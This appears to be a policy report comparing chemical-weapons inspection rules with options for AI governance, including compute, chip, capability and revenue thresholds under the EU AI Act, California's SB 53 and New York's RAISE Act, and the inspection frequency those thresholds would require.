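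A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for research or medicine is exempt from declaration and inspection. This exemption applies to each laboratory separately, whereas the nuclear exemption for plutonium applies to a state's total. Twenty laboratories making 90 g each would all be exempt, although together they would make 1.8 kg. The one-tonne limit still applies to the state's total, but the OPCW receives no reports from exempt laboratories to help it check compliance.

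States have relaxed one of these rules based on experience. Both countries involved in a transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days in advance. Since 1999, they have been able to notify it as late as the time of transfer if the shipment is for medical or diagnostic use and contains no more than 5 mg of saxitoxin, a toxin found in shellfish.

### Why declaration and inspection have separate triggers

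A declaration burdens a plant far less than an inspection, which can last four days. Because declarations and inspections have separate triggers, the OPCW can keep a long list of plants and spend its inspectors' time on a shorter one.

UK government (2025) guidance puts the Schedule 2 declaration thresholds at one-tenth of the levels at which the OPCW may inspect. *Thresholds*, from India's National Authority CWC, gives a tenfold gap as the general rule. The rule holds throughout Schedule 2, but the gap for Schedule 3 is less than sevenfold, and most plants in the fourth class have no gap. Any site that makes more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals must declare itself and is immediately eligible for inspection. For these plants, random selection and a national cap on visits limit the burden instead.

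The gap also means that the OPCW usually knows where a plant is, who owns it and what it makes for some time before the plant grows large enough that it may need inspection. States must also report national totals for each chemical on Schedules 2 and 3, including imports and exports by country. If one state reports exporting 40 tonnes of a precursor and the importing state reports receiving 25, the OPCW has a reason to ask questions, even if no single plant looks suspicious.

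Routine inspectors do not check the declarations of plants between the declaration and inspection thresholds, so a site that makes 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor but declares nine would avoid routine inspection. The OPCW might learn of the false figure from trade data or another government, but it could then visit the site only with the host's consent or through a challenge inspection.

### A plant that grows from 5 to 15 tonnes

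Suppose a plant has made 5 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 precursor for several years and plans to make 15 tonnes in 2028. Five tonnes is above the declaration threshold but below the inspection threshold. Its government reports the past year's production to the OPCW by the end of March and the next year's expected production by early November.

In early November 2027 the government declares the planned 15 tonnes. The plant then becomes eligible for inspection, before it has made any of the extra 10 tonnes, because the threshold applies to expected as well as past production. If the company instead decided on the increase in mid-2028, the government would have to declare it at least five days before the extra production began.

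*Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's National Authority CWC, tells companies above the 10-tonne level to expect a first inspection within one year of their initial declaration. The treaty's wording suits a newly declared site better than one listed for years. For this plant, the sensible reading is that the year runs from the declaration of 15 tonnes.

The inspectors give 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the plant's records with its declarations, check that none of the precursor has gone missing and take samples to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. They also assess the plant's risk, considering:

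- the toxicity of the chemicals and the end-products
- the quantity of scheduled chemicals stored on site
- the quantity of their raw materials stored on site
- the plant's production capacity
- how easily someone could convert it to make, store or load toxic chemicals

This assessment guides how often inspectors return and how closely they look. The government and the OPCW normally agree on procedures for later visits within 90 days of the first inspection. Inspectors may then visit at most twice a year, and the OPCW must choose dates the plant cannot predict.

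If production falls back to 5 tonnes in 2029, the plant remains eligible for inspection until the end of 2031, because the Schedule 2 threshold covers the previous three calendar years. A company therefore cannot avoid inspection by cutting production for a few months. The Schedule 3 threshold covers only the previous year and the next.

For most of the toxic chemicals in Part A of Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is 1 tonne, so the same plant would already have been eligible for inspection at 5 tonnes.

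### Diluted chemicals

Many commercial products contain small amounts of scheduled chemicals. The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical pose a risk. The treaty left the exact limits to later guidelines.

Member states agreed to exempt Schedule 2 precursors and Schedule 3 chemicals at concentrations up to 30 per cent. The limit for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 is stricter, at 1 per cent, or 10 per cent if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold.

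Suppose a factory buys 20 tonnes a year of an industrial fluid and uses it up in its products. If the fluid is 25 per cent Schedule 2 precursor, the factory consumes 5 tonnes of the precursor but does not have to declare any of it. At 35 per cent, it consumes 7 tonnes and must declare all of it. The limit spares thousands of users of ordinary products from having to declare, but a fixed percentage is only a rough guide to how hard the chemical is to extract, because some mixtures are easy to separate at 25 per cent and others are difficult at 35.

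### Choosing plants by weighted lottery

The OPCW selects Schedule 2 plants for inspection based on their assessed risk and the results of earlier visits. Schedule 3 and the fourth class contain too many sites for this, so the OPCW uses weighted random selection. The weights account for the fair geographical distribution of inspections and what the OPCW knows about each site and its activities. For the fourth class, the treaty also provides for proposals from member states.

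Suppose the software gives three plants weights of one, two and five. Their chances of selection in a single draw are one in eight, two in eight and five in eight. Inspectors are most likely to visit the plant with the greatest weight, but they could visit any of the three.

In any year, a state may also receive no more than three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in these two classes, up to a maximum of 20 inspections.

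| Declared sites in the state | Most inspections a year | Average chance per site at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | About 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The percentages apply if all the sites are eligible and inspectors visit none of them twice. A state with more than 340 sites can add plants without facing more inspections.

### Do inspections follow the risk?

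In 2019, the last full year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections. About 170 of them, or roughly 70 per cent, were at plants in the fourth class, which made no listed chemicals. About 40 were at Schedule 2 sites, about 20 at Schedule 3 sites and 11 at Schedule 1 facilities.

Some governments, particularly in the Non-Aligned Movement, have objected to this because the schedules rank chemicals by the risk they pose, so most of the inspection effort should go to plants that handle scheduled chemicals. Those who favour more visits to the fourth class reply that a plant's equipment matters more than what it currently makes. A modern plant that switches between many products in small batches may be easier to convert to weapons production than a huge plant built to make one Schedule 3 chemical.

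Schedule 1, the most dangerous class, received fewer visits than the fourth class but far more per site. It had fewer than 30 declared facilities, so 11 visits covered more than a third of them. The fourth class had more than 4,000 plants, so 170 visits covered about 4 per cent.

The choice of plants within the fourth class is harder to defend. A small batch plant that could quickly switch to nerve agents deserves more attention than a large plant that makes the same solvent all year, but the declarations do not give the OPCW enough detail to tell them apart reliably. With more detail, the OPCW could weight its selection better, but companies would have to disclose more about their business.

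The national cap also weakens the link between a plant's risk and its chance of inspection. At the cap, a plant in a state with 20 sites is ten times as likely to receive a visit as an identical plant in a state with 1,000. A government planning to hide weapons production in a civilian plant would find it easier to do so in the state with more sites. The cap is a political limit that prevents a few industrial countries from receiving most of the inspections, which helps persuade every member that the system is fair.

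### Challenge inspections

Routine inspectors visit only declared plants, so a secret weapons factory would never be randomly selected. To cover such sites, the treaty allows any member to request a "challenge inspection", in which the OPCW inspects any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, which makes this a stronger power than the IAEA's special inspection, for which the agency must first seek the state's agreement.

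The requesting state must identify the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken and the information behind its suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it because it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither of the two states involved may take part in the decision.

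The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It then has 24 hours to accept the boundary of the site or propose a wider one, and must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. If the state and the inspectors disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours. Inspectors may therefore wait up to 108 hours between reaching the border and entering an undeclared site.

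With the minimum notice, the accused state could have 120 hours between learning which site is under suspicion and letting the inspectors in, the same as the notice for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant. To stop the state from moving the evidence, the treaty requires it to start recording all vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they watch the exits and may inspect departing vehicles, though not people or private cars. They can also take air, soil and wastewater samples outside the fence while they wait.

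Inside, inspectors have up to 84 hours and work under managed access. Under the OPCW text, the host may cover equipment and switch off screens, as at nuclear sites, and may let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. It can also restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that inspectors can test for nerve agents without learning how a commercial drug is made. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

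No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states tend not to request one when the violator is backed by a great power, because the accuser would risk a quarrel with that power too. They therefore propose that computing anomalies should trigger such inspections automatically under a future AI treaty.

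Requesting an inspection is a considerable risk for the accuser, even when the accused state has no powerful ally. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify the request. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the five days to clean up, that state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The Executive Council then considers whether the request was an abuse and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the cost of the inspection.

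States also have milder options. One member can ask another to explain a suspicious activity and is entitled to an answer within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the member that asked can take the matter to the Executive Council, which may have experts review the evidence. After a chemical attack, the OPCW can investigate the attack itself instead of searching for the factory. In Syria, it examined reported attacks through a fact-finding mission created in 2014, and no member requested a challenge inspection there.

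## Choosing what to measure: training compute, installed chips, capability or company size

Nuclear and chemical inspectors start by measuring weight. A kilogram of plutonium is the same quantity in every country, an inspector can weigh it, and more of it makes more bombs. No quantity in AI has all three properties. Existing laws and policies measure a model's training compute, its capabilities or its developer's earnings, and US export controls measure chip speed.

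The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lists useful criteria for a threshold. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A measure can meet all three criteria and still be a poor guide to danger.

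### Training compute

A model's weights are also called parameters. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the weights. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the formula should include only that fraction.

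The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples in which a smaller model used more training compute than a larger one. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Ranking the two by size instead of compute would reverse their order.

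Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed achieved) and the running time. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

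The developer has all these figures, but outsiders seldom do. An auditor with access to the records can calculate the total from the parameters and tokens, calculate it again from the chip logs for the same weeks, and compare the results. If the first total is 10²⁵ FLOP and the second is four times as much, the auditor would know to ask about the difference, which might be failed runs, other projects or undeclared training.

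The total also depends on what counts as training. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation).

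Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be slightly over a threshold of 10²⁵ and still be within the allowed margin of error.

Three compute thresholds matter in current law. The last column shows how many H100s would reach each threshold in about 23 days at 50 per cent utilisation.

| Threshold | Where it applies | What happens above it | H100s for 23 days |
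|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU | The model normally counts as "general-purpose", with duties on documentation and copyright | 100 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | The law presumes "systemic risk", with duties on testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | California, and New York from 1 January 2027 | The model counts as a "frontier model", with duties on transparency and incident reporting | 100,000 |

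The 10²³ figure comes from the guidelines, which are not binding, and applies only to models that generate language or turn text into images or video. It is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the category even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it has one narrow use. The consultation draft proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The European Commission raised the figure after concluding that its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the law should cover.

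The 10²⁵ threshold is in the AI Act itself. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that a model will reach it, which may be before training starts. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and can cite actual or forecast test results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot cite its safeguards as grounds for exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

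According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP while staying below this threshold.

SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ training operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, which appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms the 10²⁶ figure for the final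 law.

### Installed chips

Counting chips without regard to their speed would be misleading. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, recounts that Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train software that recognised cats in pictures, and that a year later researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

US export controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

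TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its TPP is about the same for 8-bit numbers, because it performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. When the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, it made a TPP of 4,800 the main level at which an advanced chip needs an export licence for many destinations. The H100's TPP is more than three times that level.

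TPP also lets an inspector add up the capacity of different chips. The A100, the H100's predecessor, performs roughly 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 4,800. A hall with 10,000 A100s therefore has an installed capacity of about 3,000 H100-equivalents.

The EU guidelines count every operation equally toward training compute, whatever its precision. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can perform up to twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time, so its FLOP total may double without the model becoming twice as capable.

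Installed capacity is the easiest measure of AI activity to check, because manufacturers publish their chips' speeds and an inspector can use purchase records and a site visit to confirm which chips are installed. But installed capacity does not show whether the chips are training models or answering customers' questions. TPP also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how well thousands of them work together. A developer that rents its chips may have no installed capacity. A US rule of November 2026 addresses such rentals.

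The EU, California and New York laws do not set thresholds in installed chips. A scheme that did would be new, but it could use a unit that chip makers and customs officials already know.

### Capability

Measuring capability means testing what a model can do, which comes closest to what worries regulators. The United States took this approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

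The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Developers may ask the government to decide while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models.

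The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to define the threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 5 August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intended to keep the framework secret.

The EU also uses capability, but measures it against other models. Its systemic-risk category covers models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a model could be in the category at release and resemble an average model two years later. A relative standard suits a law about the frontier, but an old model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after better models appear.

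Capability tests also have weaknesses. Before training a model, a developer can only forecast how it will score. The results depend on how long the testers try, what tools they give the model and how well they phrase the tasks, so a low score may reflect weak testing. A test also covers only what its designers thought to include. The American order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

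### Company size

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use revenue to determine which developers have heavier duties. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a big company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

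In California, any frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. The civil penalties in this part of the law, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces no fine under it.

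Revenue is easy to check because accountants and tax authorities already do so. It shows which companies can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. A new laboratory might raise $5 billion from investors, spend much of it on training and have almost no sales. Under a test based on the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue grows from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027 would not count as "large" until 2028.

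California's lawmakers chose this tradeoff deliberately. During debate on the bill, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and stopped covering models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. These were among several changes meant to address opponents' objections. In the final law, lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

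New York originally measured company size by spending. The first version of the RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amendment replaced the spending test for developers with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and the amended text has no separate test for distilled models. Compute spending was more closely tied to the risks the law addresses, since it would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no customers. But two companies may pay very different prices for the same chips, and a regulator would need to see their contracts to check what they spent.

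New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, regardless of how much compute they use.

### Does training compute track risk?

Cohere argues that compute thresholds rest on two weak assumptions: that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Cohere would be subject to rules based on these thresholds if it trained a large enough model.

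Cohere argues against the first by pointing out that better data, better training methods and new designs can improve a model without more compute. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, which did worse than Llama-3 8B despite having 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which the developers reported as 3.5 trillion for Falcon and about 15 trillion for Llama. With those counts, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama. Llama therefore used about a fifth as much compute, a far smaller gap than the difference in parameters suggests.

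Cohere notes, against the second, that risk also depends on the training data, the safeguards and how people use the model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked, made some allowance for training data. Its general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but for models using biological sequence data it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Like the effective kilogram in nuclear inspection, the lower threshold gave more weight to more sensitive material.

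The objection has since grown stronger because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which used to be a small finishing step. The simple formula misses part of the compute this stage uses. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a developer generates ten attempts at each task and trains on only one, each token it trains on takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to learn from. The total is about 26, more than four times the six the formula gives. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and the EU guidelines count discarded samples, so the rules cover this work if the developer keeps proper logs.

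The larger difficulty, as De Mooy warns, is that low-compute steps after the main training run can add capabilities without taking a model over the threshold. Distillation raises a similar problem in the EU, because the parent model's compute does not count towards the smaller model's total.

The thresholds also don't count compute used at run time. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and often do better when they reason for longer. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The training compute is the same in both cases, but the model may be able to solve problems with the longer reasoning that it can't solve without it. Installed capacity is more informative here because it limits how many copies of a model a holder can run at once and for how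 long.

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that the threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and wants regulators to pair it with tests for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Cohere itself accepts that compute is quantifiable, that outsiders can verify it, and that developers often know it early.

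This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, because tests can show that they are weak and the EU lets their providers argue for exemption from the extra duties. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the tests. A screen therefore needs a way to bring in models it missed. In the EU, the Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. SB 53 has no equivalent, so it does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable that model is.

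### Is compute like nuclear material?

AI chips and nuclear material are both physical, so inspectors can count them, and both come from a demanding industrial process. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that this makes them easier to control. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, just as training a leading model requires advanced chips, and few actors have either.

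In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines it depends on, whereas there are nine nuclear powers. He favours an international agency that would know where the largest data centres are, check that no chips or model weights go missing, and audit models against agreed standards.

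The number of nuclear powers is a poor comparison for the number of chip suppliers, because it counts owners of weapons rather than suppliers. The nearest equivalent of TSMC is a company that enriches uranium. Brundage's point about concentration still holds for new chips, since an agency could record each one as it left the factory, but concentration among suppliers would not help the agency find chips that buyers already have.

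Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison for three reasons:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb.
- Nobody can reliably keep others from getting what they need to build AI. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, the lead of today's chip makers is temporary, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips.
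- A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with performance.

They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They would prefer to build on international standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, had also argued that AI and nuclear technology were too different for the IAEA to be a good model.

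Horowitz and Kahn's argument about exclusion is strongest against attempts to deny other countries AI altogether, but inspection is less restrictive. Nuclear safeguards let a state use as much uranium as it likes for peaceful purposes, provided it declares the material and inspectors can account for it. An AI inspectorate could likewise count chips that every country was free to buy, although smuggling would make its count incomplete.

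AI's value increases gradually, which is a bigger problem for anyone setting a threshold. No known amount of training compute separates harmless models from dangerous ones, whereas the IAEA can at least tie its "significant quantity" of nuclear material to a physical event, a nuclear explosion.

Chips also differ from nuclear material in being reusable, which affects how an inspectorate would account for them. Eight kilograms of plutonium can go into a bomb only once, but 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days and then begin another, which allows about 15 such runs a year. In this respect chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. An inventory of chips therefore shows what a holder could produce, but not what it has produced.

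Technical progress also changes what developers can do with a given number of chips or operations, whereas a kilogram of plutonium-239 is the same today as it was in 1980. An H100 is more than three times as fast as an A100, and better training methods let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations. Measuring capacity in TPP corrects for faster chips but not for better methods.

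The most serious difference is that model weights can be copied. Stealing plutonium shrinks the stock, so the year-end count can reveal the loss, but copying weights leaves the original and every chip in place, so the accounts would show no equivalent of "material unaccounted for". Inspectors can keep accounts of chips, but to protect weights they would have to rely on computer security and access records.

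Brundage thinks an agency could probably track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, because each involves billions of dollars of investment, but that tracking the top 100 would be much harder, and the top 1,000 harder still. The agency might also struggle to discover that a company had switched off an important safety feature. The IAEA bases its detection goals on how long a state would need to turn material into a bomb, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at about a year. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or even seconds, though others may take months. If he is right about the fastest ones, scheduled visits could not catch them in time.

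### Published or secret thresholds

A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations can tell from SB 53 that the law will apply, while one subject to a secret cyber benchmark has to ask the NSA. De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. She adds that they cannot meaningfully challenge a decision they do not understand.

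There are still reasons for secrecy. A detailed cyber test could serve as a list of useful attacks and reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. Developers might also train a model to score just below a published level. Cohere similarly worries that compute thresholds may encourage companies to arrange their training around the number without reducing risk.

Regulators can publish some parts of a system and keep others secret. De Mooy points to export controls, where agencies have for decades published limits on encryption and computer performance while keeping their assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, with classified tests for the models it selects. She would also publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the steps by which the NSA director decides. Chemical weapons inspections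 are similar in that the tonnage thresholds are public but plants cannot predict when inspectors will come.

Even if the NSA published its passing score, a capability threshold would be less predictable than a compute threshold, because a developer would still have to train the model to learn its exact score. This is a practical reason to apply a measure that developers know in advance, such as planned compute, before the tests.

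### One measure or several

A rule can apply only when a model or its developer meets all of several conditions, or when any one of them is met. California requires both high compute and high revenue before its heavier duties apply, which spares more companies but misses more risks. The EU applies its heavier duties to a model that meets either the compute threshold or the Commission's criteria for designation, which covers more risks and more companies.

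The table applies both laws to three invented developers, assuming that each sells its model in the EU and California.

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Under the EU's AI Act | Under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established software company | 4 × 10²⁵ | $3 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| New laboratory with rich investors | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | Presumed systemic risk | Lighter duties only |
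| Start-up with a distilled model | 5 × 10²⁴ | $10 million | General-purpose duties, unless the Commission designates the model | Not covered |

If the start-up's model turned out to be the best of the three at hacking, only the EU's power of designation or the American cyber benchmark could bring it under closer review. The Commission would have to learn about the model before designating it, and the American benchmark would apply only if the start-up voluntarily offered the model to the government.

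Adding measures makes a scheme harder to evade but also harder to follow. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original RAISE Act combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, before New York adopted California's definition. De Mooy would also check whether a model changes substantially after training, how the developer releases it, how many people use it and what incidents it causes. A regulator can learn most of this only after a model exists, so these measures are better suited to moving a model between tiers than to deciding which developers to cover at the start.

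Revenue is most useful for deciding how much paperwork a company can reasonably handle. Low revenue is a poor reason to excuse a developer from reporting a serious incident, because a small company's incident may do just as much harm. California requires all frontier developers to report such incidents but reserves its fines for large ones, which weakens the duty for the companies with the fewest staff to look for problems. Which companies the law should cover is still under discussion in California. Singer and colleagues (2026) list this question in *Trust but Verify* among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years, and note that New York and Illinois have already followed California's approach.

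## Setting the threshold and exempting small holdings

AI laws mostly set their thresholds in training compute, but inspectors can count chips more easily than the operations those chips perform. A scheme that inspects data centres therefore has to convert a limit on training compute into a number of chips, and decide which holders are small enough to exempt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as pragmatic compromises, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp cutoff.

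### From a training limit to a number of chips

The formula for training compute, rearranged, gives the time a holder needs to reach a limit:

seconds needed = training limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

A company running 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At that rate, it takes about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 290 days to reach 10²⁵ and eight years to reach 10²⁶.

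How often inspectors need to visit this company depends on the limit they are enforcing. If the limit is 10²⁶, annual visits leave a wide margin. If it is 10²⁵, the company could start a forbidden run the day after an annual visit and finish it 75 days before the next one. If it is 10²⁴, the company could complete 12 runs in a year, and even monthly visits might come a day too late.

A designer can also choose the detection time first, the longest acceptable delay between the start of a forbidden run and its discovery, and calculate the number of chips from it. The table shows roughly how many H100s it would take to reach each limit within that time, again at 40 per cent of peak speed.

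| Detection time | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| One year | 80 | 790 | 7,900 |

An inspectorate enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP with quarterly visits would have to inspect every holder with 3,200 H100s or more. In practice it would want a lower threshold, because inspectors need time to study what they find and act on it. With a threshold of 1,600, a 10²⁵ FLOP run at any exempt site would be less than half finished after 90 days.

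These numbers assume that inspectors would recognise a run in progress. But a developer can save a partly trained model, use the chips to answer customers' questions on the day of the visit and resume training afterwards. A visit therefore limits how long a run can go undetected only if inspectors also see reliable records of what the chips have done since the previous visit.

The right threshold also depends on how fast the chips are assumed to run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) considers a holder with 16 H100s. Using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent of peak speed, the holder reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. With 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of peak speed, the same chips would take 18 days and five years. Since the holder chooses the number format, a cautious designer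 would assume the fastest one that works for training.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

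The treaty sets the threshold as low as sixteen chips because it is meant to stop large training runs altogether. By the drafters' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A government that only wanted to test the leading models could set its training limit 100 times higher, and its chip threshold would rise in proportion.

Inspectors must also be able to find the holders above the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy as well. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and argues that as a threshold falls, finding hidden sites becomes impractical before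 tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones does. Below 10,000 chips, inspectors would depend much more on sales records, informants and honest declarations. A threshold of 16 would bind honest holders long before inspectors could reliably enforce it against anyone hiding chips.

### Exempting by amount, use or technical condition

An exemption by amount is the easiest to check, because the inspector only has to count. It should leave a margin below the number of chips that could reach the limit, to give some protection if a few exempt holders secretly work together or if training becomes more efficient before the rules are revised. Nuclear safeguards exempt plutonium only up to an eighth of a significant quantity, and the same fraction of 3,200 H100s would be 400.

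Exemptions based on use spare holders whose work is harmless, even when it is large. Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and could allow some of these runs to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under its oversight. But a hospital's chips can train a general-purpose model as soon as someone loads different software. An inspector therefore has to examine the work itself to confirm how the chips are used, which is more intrusive than counting them. A company might reveal more to keep its exemption than it would have without one.

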